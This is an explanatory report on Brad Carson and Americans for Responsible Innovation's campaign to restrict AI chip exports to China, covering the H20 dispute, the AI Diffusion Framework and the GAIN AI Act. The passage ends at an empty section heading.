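# Brad Carson and Americans for Responsible Innovation on AI Chip Exports to China

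## Brad Carson, ARI and the US chip controls up to January 2025

Brad Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and a former Pentagon official. He is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for rules on artificial intelligence. Since January 2025 he and ARI have also pressed the US government to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

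These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures. AI developers need them to train models on huge quantities of data and to run the trained models, a process called inference. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes a bipartisan consensus, from the first Trump administration through Biden's, that China should not have the best chips. Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips to meet domestic demand, so an American ban limits the country's compute, or processing capacity for AI. Opponents of the bans reply that they deprive American firms of revenue and give Chinese firms a reason to build their own chips.

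### Carson's career

How much Carson's Pentagon background lends to his case on chips depends on what the jobs were.

| Years | Post | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | Special assistant to the Secretary of Defense, as a White House Fellow | Special projects |
| 2001–2005 | US Representative, Oklahoma's 2nd district | Environment, transport, education |
| 2008–2009 | Intelligence officer in Iraq | Weapons intelligence teams with a bomb-disposal battalion |
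| 2012–2014 | General Counsel of the Army | Law: procurement, ethics, budget, personnel |
| 2014–2015 | Under Secretary of the Army | Budget and management |
| 2015–2016 | Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness | Personnel, readiness, military health care |
| 2021–2025 | President of the University of Tulsa | University administration |

Most of this comes from Carson's CV at the University of Virginia (2019), with one correction. The CV lists him as Army under secretary until 2016, but KGOU's *Former Congressman Brad Carson Tapped For Top Pentagon Post* (2015) reported in July that he had been acting in the Defense Department post since April, and described the Army job as a previous one. President Obama nominated him to hold the Defense post permanently, but he left in April 2016, before the Senate had confirmed him.

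Nothing in the list concerns export controls, and the CV does not mention China. Manning (2014), in *Carson sworn in as 31st Under Secretary of U.S. Army*, lists his duties as Under Secretary as the budget, diversity in the ranks, business transformation and energy efficiency. Technology is a small part of his record. In the CV, Carson claims expertise in cyberlaw from his time as general counsel, and after the Pentagon he advised defence clients at Boston Consulting Group on subjects including automation and AI.

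In a late-2025 interview, Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, Carson said that his understanding of how the Pentagon makes policy, together with his expertise in AI, left him "almost uniquely positioned" to comment on AI and defence. That seems fair on questions such as how the military should buy or staff a new technology, but his background supports claims about how much a particular chip would help the Chinese army less well. Some signatories of ARI's letters have more directly relevant experience, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, an ARI release about a later bill, lists Carson among the signatories as a former acting Under Secretary of Defense, without the words "for Personnel and Readiness".

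### ARI, Public First and their money

Carson and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, the group's page about itself. They launched it publicly in March 2024. It is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category that lets nonprofits lobby. The group says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Its named donors include Carson, Gastfriend, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, was called Open Philanthropy when it recommended a two-year, $3 million grant to ARI under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

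Most of ARI's agenda is domestic. In 2025 it fought proposals in Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. It backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes social media platforms remove intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without the subject's consent. It has also pushed for better government data on AI and jobs. When Coruzant asked Carson what reasonable guardrails look like, he talked about transparency from the leading AI companies and testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, coach a child into self-harm, or help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but he did not mention chips.

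Carson's other organisation, Public First, works on elections. He created it in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and allied super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Carson and Stewart set it up to counter Leading the Future, another super PAC network. Capital Brief reports that executives from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future to oppose AI regulation.

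The AI company Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists export controls on AI chips among the priorities of Public First Action and its super PACs, along with transparency and the defence of state laws. The Spokesman-Review reported that an allied super PAC would run advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, promoting his support for keeping chips away from China.

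Anthropic has a commercial stake in this. Chipmakers profit from selling to China, as Khawam points out, while AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would buy the chips. Anthropic says that the policies it supports are not for its own benefit, because they mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That reply is reasonable for transparency rules, but it does not really cover chip controls, which burden Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese rivals. However, the money went to Public First Action, not ARI, and ARI had taken its position on chips a year before the first donation, so the gifts cannot explain where that position came from. Public First Action's other donors are harder to identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* contrasts Public First Action's use of a 501(c)(4), which can keep its donors private, with Leading the Future's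 super PAC, which names all of its donors.

### How the chip controls work

An export control bars the sale of certain goods abroad or requires the seller to get a licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips and decides on the licences. It uses numerical limits to define which chips are restricted, so designers can make chips that stay just under them.

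The first broad rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with high interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip passes data to other chips. These included Nvidia's A100 and H100. To keep selling in China, Nvidia cut the interconnect speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips there as the A800 and H800. This was legal, and the chips were still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

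BIS rewrote the test on 17 October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the new version in detail. The interconnect limit went, and for data-centre chips two measures took over. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and it stands in for how advanced the chip is. The thresholds work like this:

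- A chip needs a full licence at a performance of 4,800 or more, or at 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. For China, BIS would refuse in most cases.
- A chip needs an expedited licence for China if its performance is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92.
- Below those lines a company can generally ship the chip freely.

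A hypothetical data-centre chip with a performance of 2,300 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of about 2.9. It falls below both the performance threshold of 2,400 and the density threshold of 3.2, so its maker can sell it in China without seeking permission. If the same performance came from 380 square millimetres, the density would be about 6.1 and the maker would need a full licence. The density rule stops buyers from getting round the controls with large numbers of small, modern chips, but it still allows a big chip with much of its arithmetic hardware switched off.

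Nvidia designed the H20, announced in November 2023, to fit that gap. The chip had fewer working cores than the H100 but kept high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged with the processor. Memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can run a big model, but the 2023 thresholds were based on arithmetic performance alone. The H20 was therefore much weaker for training but still good for inference, which is why it became the subject of a separate dispute in 2025.

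The 2023 rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, for example, could not simply order chips that Alibaba itself could not. Chinese companies could still rent time on restricted chips from cloud providers abroad, and CSET analysts expected BIS to address this next. They also said it was unclear whether any of these controls would slow China's military use of AI.

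### The AI Diffusion Framework

By the end of 2024, BIS was drafting the Framework for AI Diffusion, a licensing system for almost the whole world. Industry groups objected before it was published, warning in a coalition letter on the website of SIIA (2024), a software industry association, that restricting chips would alienate partner countries and create an opportunity for China in places where demand for computing was growing. By contrast, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 2 January urging BIS to go ahead. They acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about the draft's complexity, and asked for clear red lines, such as no advanced GPUs for any country that hosts a Chinese military base.

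ARI joined in on 7 January 2025, six days before the rule came out, calling for a strong framework that covered both advanced GPUs and the weights of closed models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. In *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*, MacKenzie quotes Carson as saying, "We have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI." Carson also said that the Chinese Communist Party would exploit any loophole, and predicted that Big Tech would "whine and moan".

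The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out the rules on 13 January. The United States and 18 partners could trade chips without licences. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would still be refused. For all other countries, BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota, and refuse after that. Small orders did not count towards the quota. Large cloud companies could get one authorisation to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries and put no more than 7% in any other single country. The controls on model weights covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download.

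The framework changed little for direct sales to China. Carson praised its new controls, which applied to other countries. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds New AI Export Control Framework*, he said that adversaries were trying to get American technology through intermediary countries, and that the US would not send missile blueprints to countries collaborating with China. The comparison suits model weights better than chips. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model for good, whereas someone who buys a GPU has to house, power and eventually replace it, and does not gain the knowledge to make another. Carson also said there was still work to do on open models.

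In a company statement, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a 200-page "regulatory morass", drafted in secret, that "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He said it would control technology already common in gaming PCs and weaken American competitiveness. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and Finkle's security claim is hard to defend because Chinese firms were already using subsidiaries and rented servers to reach restricted chips. His point about gaming PCs also looks weak because the rule exempted small orders.

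The coalition's worry about partner countries is the better objection, and ARI did not answer it in its January releases. A country that hits its quota has a reason to look for another supplier. It is unclear how soon it could have found one in China, since Chinese factories could not supply their own market, but over ten years the risk is real. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control of the technology, promotion of American products and leverage in deals with other countries. Carson's statements dealt almost entirely with control of the technology.

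The framework never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but earlier that month the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule. In MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, Carson called the framework an important step and said the administration should now plug the leaks. He also said that it had "prevented" adversaries and their trading partners from getting American chips and weights. This overstates the framework's effect, because the rule had not yet bound anyone and would still have let most of those trading partners receive chips up to their quota.

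### Safety rules and the race with China

Carson wants AI companies to slow down and test their products, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead. He does not seem to have published a full account of how he reconciles the two, though his and ARI's statements suggest part of one. ARI counts damage to national security among the harms AI can do, and "maintaining America's lead" is one of its ten founding principles, alongside avoiding regulatory capture and regulating according to risk. Carson told Coruzant that AI might automate all cognitive labour and bring "extraordinary danger". Someone who believes that has a reason to want AI regulated at home and kept from a hostile government.

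Supporting chip controls also makes political sense, though this is an inference and Carson has not said so explicitly. Leading the Future argues that state safety rules could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. That argument is much weaker if export controls keep China well behind, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to test its models. Chip controls also attract Republicans who might never sign a letter about AI safety.

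The objection is that talk of a race helps the people who want no rules at all. On a Brookings podcast in June 2026, Ryan Hass said that the Trump administration often uses the race with China to explain why it wants to limit regulation of AI companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin goes further and rejects the idea, common in Washington, that whoever first builds an AI as capable as a person will soon have one that rules the world. Neither was talking about Carson, but the objection applies to ARI because once a safety group has agreed that the United States must not fall behind, an opponent can use the same premise against the next safety bill.

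How much this weakens Carson's position depends on which argument he is making. In January 2025 he spoke of stopping the rapid advance of AI among US adversaries. That goal is consistent with testing and transparency at home, because slowing China down does not require American companies to go any faster. By the time of the GAIN AI Act, later that year, he was saying that American labs should get the chips first so that they could develop the best AI. That argument favors speed and is much harder to reconcile with restraint.

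Carson does not appear to have answered the objection directly. The closest thing to an answer is *Brad Carson*, an interview on The Trajectory about relations between the US and China over artificial general intelligence. The podcast's summary says that his focus is on "responsibility, understanding, and restraint" and warns that fear could become a strategic liability. The wording is the podcast's, and the position it describes is considerably less confrontational than playing hardball.

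## The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip, April to September 2025

In early April 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the orders came to about 1.3 million chips and would more than double the number of H20s in China.

On 11 April, Carson wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), he asked BIS to confirm that export controls covered the H20, to bring the restriction forward so that Nvidia could not fill the rush orders first, and to give companies a clear timetable for complying. In MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*, Carson called access to advanced chips the "bottleneck" in China's development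 of AI.

The following Tuesday the Commerce Department confirmed that H20 exports would need a licence. Eric Gastfriend, ARI's co-founder, called the decision "a smart move" in MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. The letter probably did not cause the decision, because only two working days separated them and Carson himself had referred to earlier statements by the administration that it meant to restrict the chip. Still, the outcome was not settled when he wrote. NPR had reported on 9 April that the White House had backed off a crackdown after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

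BIS could move this fast because an existing rule bars sending chips to China for use in a supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 single-precision petaflops in 41,600 cubic feet or less. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that level. To comply, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate clusters. Shortly after the think tank published this, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the exports broke the supercomputer rule.

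### The July reversal

The ban lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company was applying for licences to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had promised to grant them. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*, Lutnick said the resumption was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, metals whose export China had restricted in April.

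On 28 July Carson and 19 others asked Lutnick to reverse course, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The signatories included Matt Pottinger, former National Security Agency general counsel Stewart Baker, and Oren Cass, founder of the think tank American Compass. They said the issue was "not a question of trade" and argued that the H20 would speed up China's frontier AI, that making it used scarce parts American buyers needed, that the Chinese military would use it, and that allowing its sale to China would weaken export controls generally.

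In April, however, Carson had told Lutnick that limiting the H20 would give the administration "additional leverage" on trade, and had compared the limit with China's restrictions on rare earths. The two letters can be partly reconciled, since a government may ban a chip for security reasons and also welcome the bargaining power that follows, and most of the April letter was about security. But the July position is sounder, because leverage is useful only if the government is willing to lift the ban in exchange for something, and it should keep a ban that protects national security. Because Carson had recommended the ban partly for the leverage, he was badly placed to object when Lutnick bargained with it.

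In August the administration let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, a charge that Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) describe as an export fee in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*. The fee did not address the security objection, because it did not change how useful the chips might be to the Chinese army.

### What the H20 is good at

A chip can be bad at training and good at inference because the two jobs strain different parts of it. When a language model receives a prompt, it processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel. This stage, called prefill, keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, as training does. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. For every new token, the chip must reread the model's weights from memory, along with a growing store of results from earlier tokens, called the KV cache.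 The arithmetic units are idle for most of decode while this data loads, so memory speed limits how fast the chip can generate text.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives the H20 a peak of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100. But the H20's memory is larger and faster. Somala's *Ban the H20* lists 96 gigabytes at 4.0 terabytes a second for the H20, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100.

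Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, for a single user. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and in decode it also takes one full read of the 70 gigabytes of weights. If both chips run at their rated peaks and the KV cache is small enough to ignore, the times are:

| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Process a 10,000-token prompt | 4.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
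| Write a 1,000-token answer | 17.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Write a 10,000-token answer | 175 seconds | 209 seconds |

The two chips finish the short answer within a second of each other, but the H20 finishes the long one about half a minute sooner. Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer, so their rise made the H20 more valuable than it had looked when BIS wrote the 2023 rule.

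The H20 loses this lead when a company serves many users at once, because a single read of the weights then produces a token for each user and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. In this example, the H100 overtakes it at about 45 simultaneous requests. Long conversations help the H20, because each user's KV cache takes up memory and the H20 has 26 gigabytes left after loading the weights, while the H100 has 10.

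The claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference goes back to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which put the advantage at over 20% before the H20 had entered mass production. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, repeated the figure, and both ARI letters relied on its work. Somala specifies that the H20's shorter delay between tokens applies when the chip handles few requests at a time (low batch sizes). Carson left out such conditions in April and overstated the H20's advantage when he called it "significantly more powerful" than the H100 for inference.

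The signatories had good grounds for their wider point that the H20 would help Chinese companies build better models as well as run them. Developers now use inference during training, to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. How much computing power the $16 billion order would have added depends on the measure. The Institute for Progress compared the number of chips and called the order more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had 200,000 GPUs and was then the world's largest. If all of those GPUs were H100s, the order would have roughly matched Colossus's arithmetic performance and had about eight times its memory speed.

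### Scarce parts and weaker controls

The argument about scarce parts is based on the H20's need for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging from TSMC, which the Blackwell chips that American companies were queuing for also require. The July signatories pointed out that Blackwells were reportedly sold out until the last quarter of 2025. If factories are at full capacity, making an extra H20 means fewer chips for someone else. This applies only to new production, because Nvidia cannot turn a finished H20 into a Blackwell.

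Their other figure is less convincing. They cited research finding that projected American data centres would need 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, and called that scenario unlikely even without Chinese buyers. But such high demand may only show that the projections are inflated. ARI still made the scarcity argument central to its case for the GAIN AI Act that autumn.

The signatories predicted that the reversal would affect export controls more generally, confusing allies and encouraging Beijing to ask for more. Later events fit the prediction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that developments in January 2026, including new licensing for a stronger Nvidia chip, sent "mixed signals" about American aims. According to Feith's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the administration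 also shelved a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm after Beijing threatened retaliation. But the H20 reversal is hard to blame for all of this, because China's hold over rare earths let it demand concessions whether or not Lutnick had made the first one.

### Chips as China's bottleneck

Carson's claim about the bottleneck has held up well on the quantity of chips. In June 2026 David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told senators that compute was China's "principal chokepoint". He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, Nvidia's leading Blackwell chip, in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. This is not independent support, because Feith and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress had both signed the July letter. But Chinese executives have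 said much the same. DeepSeek's chief executive, for example, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, instead used satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated how much power each building could use from the number and size of the cooling units, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. Their estimate for the site was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by SpaceX, or about an eighth at the top of the range.

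Estimates of total production agree with the evidence from Horinger, which is only one site. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. By a simple calculation, the H20s ordered in April 2025 would have provided two or three times as much compute as Horinger, enough to matter given China's shortage.

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026), in the China Securities Journal, gives DeepSeek's performance figures for Ascend 950DT machines handling large-scale public traffic. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the model typically began its answer in under a third of a second and then wrote 138 tokens a second. So Huawei's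 chips can now do the kind of work Chinese companies wanted the H20 for.

Chinese AI developers still cannot get enough chips. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in October, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", though they expect it to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. The shortage may ease as Chinese factories expand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Smuggled chips, which ARI wrote about separately in August 2025, also reduce the shortage.

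### Use by the Chinese military

The July signatories said they fully expected the People's Liberation Army to use both the H20 and the models it supports. They pointed to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's strategy of adapting commercial technology for the armed forces, and to a US official's statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. An Nvidia spokesperson told Nextgov that the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the administration had full visibility of every sale. The administration would not learn from the sales how buyers later used the chips.

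Later reporting makes Nvidia's flat denial hard to defend. The New York Times found in June 2026 that the Chinese military had been openly seeking Nvidia chips since 2019, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. In his testimony, Feith cited a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese army, both already on the US blacklist, had bought from the server maker Super Micro. Huang has called worries about military use overblown and says Chinese products can now do much of what Nvidia's do.

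None of this reporting is specifically about the H20, and the army's interest in a chip doesn't show that it would gain a military advantage from it. The army also needs far fewer chips than ByteDance, and could probably get enough from smugglers or Huawei even under a strict ban, which partly supports Huang's point about Chinese substitutes. The military argument is more persuasive when applied to China's AI industry as a whole, because the army can use whatever models Chinese companies build. But that version depends on the bottleneck argument and adds little to it.

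### Keeping China dependent

The main argument for selling the H20 is that it keeps Chinese developers on American technology. A developer who can buy Nvidia chips writes software for them, and moving that software to another company's chips later takes time and money. Huawei also loses sales and the expert customers who would find the faults in its products. Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", while staying a step ahead of what China could build for itself.

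David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, worried about the rest of the world too. If Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, he said, "that means we lost". Castro, the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Allowing Nvidia’s H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership* that lost sales would reduce the research spending behind America's lead. He said strict controls would push Chinese firms outside the American ecosystem and erode US influence over AI standards. He also thought it unfair to block a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

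Cass answered in MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* that American executives had handed over technology in the hope of a lasting foothold in China and "were duped, and then discarded" once China had its own alternatives. When the administration approved a stronger chip that December, Baker told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that keeping China dependent in this way was "a delusion", because Beijing would push for a domestic industry whatever Washington sold it. Feith later gave the examples of solar, batteries and high-speed rail, industries that China built up without comparable American controls to provoke it.

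DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei is the best evidence for Castro's side. According to Shan and Patel, Huawei had no leading AI lab to prove that its chips worked until it partnered with DeepSeek. Export controls surely made DeepSeek more willing, but Beijing was pushing it toward Huawei regardless. The Institute for Progress says the Chinese government made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though the company owned Nvidia chips it could have used, and that a training run failed as a result.

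H20 sales probably wouldn't have taken many customers from Huawei, either. Huawei could not make enough chips for China, so H20s would mostly have added to the country's supply. In September 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because of this shortage. The global spread of Huawei chips that Sacks feared was therefore still some way off, and selling more Nvidia chips to China might even have brought it closer by leaving Huawei with some of its own chips to export.

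Beijing's own response weakened the dependence argument most, because developers cannot become dependent on a chip that their government stops them from buying. Chinese authorities warned companies against buying the H20, and in September 2025 the internet regulator banned the largest ones from buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. ARI said in MacKenzie's *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia AI chips* that building American technology markets around Chinese demand had always carried serious risks.

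The warnings were also awkward for ARI. The July signatories had called the H20 "critical to China's AI ambitions", but two months later Beijing was rejecting it. Beijing may have put Huawei's growth ahead of a quick gain in compute, or hoped that Washington would offer something better. Either way, it evidently thought China could manage without the H20.

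## The GAIN AI Act and the H200 decision, September to December 2025

After failing to stop the H20 sales, Carson backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American customers ahead of Chinese ones in the queue for advanced chips. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill to which Congress often attaches other measures.

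### How the bill would work

*GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the amendment's text in the Congressional Record, keeps the lower performance and density thresholds of the 2023 export rule. It also counts a chip as advanced if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, its interconnect bandwidth is at least 1,100, or the two add up to at least 1,700. This closes the gap that Nvidia had used for the H20, which has a performance score of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400, but a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second.

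Sellers would need a licence to export these chips to any country outside certain exempt groups, which include the closest US allies. Stricter conditions apply to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and to any country that US intelligence finds is hosting, or means to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities. To sell there, a company must certify that:

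- it announced the planned sale, with the price and quantity, gave American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms, and put them first;
- it has no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- it cannot foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers;
- it is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

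BIS must refuse the licence if the certification is missing, and may refuse it even if the certification is provided. A non-binding passage in the amendment says BIS should refuse licences for any chip with a performance of 4,800 or more, even with the certification.

Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips and American customers order 90,000. It can offer the other 10,000 to a Chinese buyer, but it must announce the sale first. If American firms then ask for 4,000 of them, the Chinese buyer can get at most 6,000, and only if the company can make the remaining certifications and BIS grants the licence. If American customers instead order 120,000 chips, the company has a backlog of 20,000 and cannot certify, so the Chinese buyer gets nothing.

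The amendment's effect depends heavily on what counts as a "backlog", which it does not define. A stand-alone version introduced on 6 November, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), defines it as a documented American order that the seller cannot fill within commercially standard lead times. If a year's wait is standard, a company could have a year's worth of unfilled orders and still report no backlog. The 20,000 extra orders in the example would then count only if those customers faced an unusually long wait. The company would still have to certify that the sale would not reduce production for Americans.

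### Were chips scarce?

Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass argued for the bill in a letter to Senate leaders on 9 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They said that the industry was short of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and that some analysts expected the shortage to last through 2028. As in July, they argued that chips for China would use up parts that American buyers needed. They also pointed out that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked up about 12 months ahead. They had more recent evidence from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had told investors on 27 August that "everything's sold out", including the H100 and H200.

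Nvidia gave a different account when it argued against the bill. According to Carson and Cass, it suggested that customers could easily get advanced chips and that cloud companies had plenty to rent out. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell quotes the company as saying that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world. He also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

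Huang's remark suggests that there was a shortage. Nvidia could still have been right that its H20 sales deprived nobody, if it was selling finished chips that no American wanted. The bill would handle that case badly, because a backlog for a "comparable" chip is enough to block a sale. The bill could therefore keep H20s in a warehouse without getting any American customer a chip sooner.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that electricity was becoming a tighter limit than chips. Microsoft's finance chief had said the company was short of space and power rather than processors, and Amazon's chief executive had said power was perhaps the bottleneck, though chips might become the bottleneck later. Both companies are donors to Brookings, as the article discloses, but the executives were speaking to investors. Their experience is weaker evidence about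 the startups and universities in ARI's letter, because those buyers cannot place orders as large.

The shortage seems to have continued. In August 2026, Huang said that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher" than Nvidia's forecast (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Carson and Cass appear to have been right that buyers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply.

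### What the bill would have cost Nvidia

Carson and Cass also argued that if Nvidia was right to deny a chip shortage, it could fill every American order, certify that it had done so and sell the rest to China without difficulty. It would then have no reason to oppose the bill.

Howell replies that the paperwork would slow deliveries whether or not chips were scarce. He quotes David Sacks, who called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei". The extra delay for China would have been modest, since the H20 already needed a licence and the notice period added three weeks. Other countries had more to lose. *GAIN or Lose act?*, from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, cites a Semiconductor Industry Association warning that the proposal would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and to technology such as games consoles.

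That warning broadly fits the September text, which required licences for exports far beyond China. Carson and Cass had assured senators that the bill put "no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies, which was wrong for any partner outside the exempt groups. The November version largely fixed this by limiting the new requirement to data-centre chips and to buyers located or headquartered in listed countries, including China.

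Brookings raises two further problems. A Chinese buyer who knows that an American can take over the deal at the last minute will offer less, and foreign chipmakers can exploit information in the public notice. The second problem applies mainly to the September text, because the November bill lets sellers keep prices and customers' names private. The November bill's certification requirement is harder to fix. A seller must certify that it cannot reasonably foresee a backlog over the next 12 months, and officials who already know how demand turned out may judge that forecast harshly. A cautious company with chips to spare might therefore give up a legal sale.

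The letter's argument is therefore overstated. The bill would have hurt Nvidia even in a glut, though probably far less than in a shortage, when the bill would have shut the company out of China altogether.

Americans for Prosperity is more worried about that larger loss. Designing a chip costs billions of dollars, but each extra copy is cheap to make, so foreign sales help pay for the next design. The argument is sound, but Nvidia has done very well with almost no Chinese sales. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about double the year before. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, so it was not short of money for research.

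Howell's complaint that the bill is protectionist is harder to answer. The bill limits chip exports according to American demand, but a chip that would help the Chinese army is just as dangerous after American customers have bought all they want. In July Carson had signed a letter saying that the H20 was not a question of trade, and two months later he was backing a rule about which customers could buy chips first. The bill did have a political advantage, because Carson and Cass could present it as an "America First" measure. Banks promoted it in similar terms on Steve Bannon's podcast.

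### The Senate vote and the October letter

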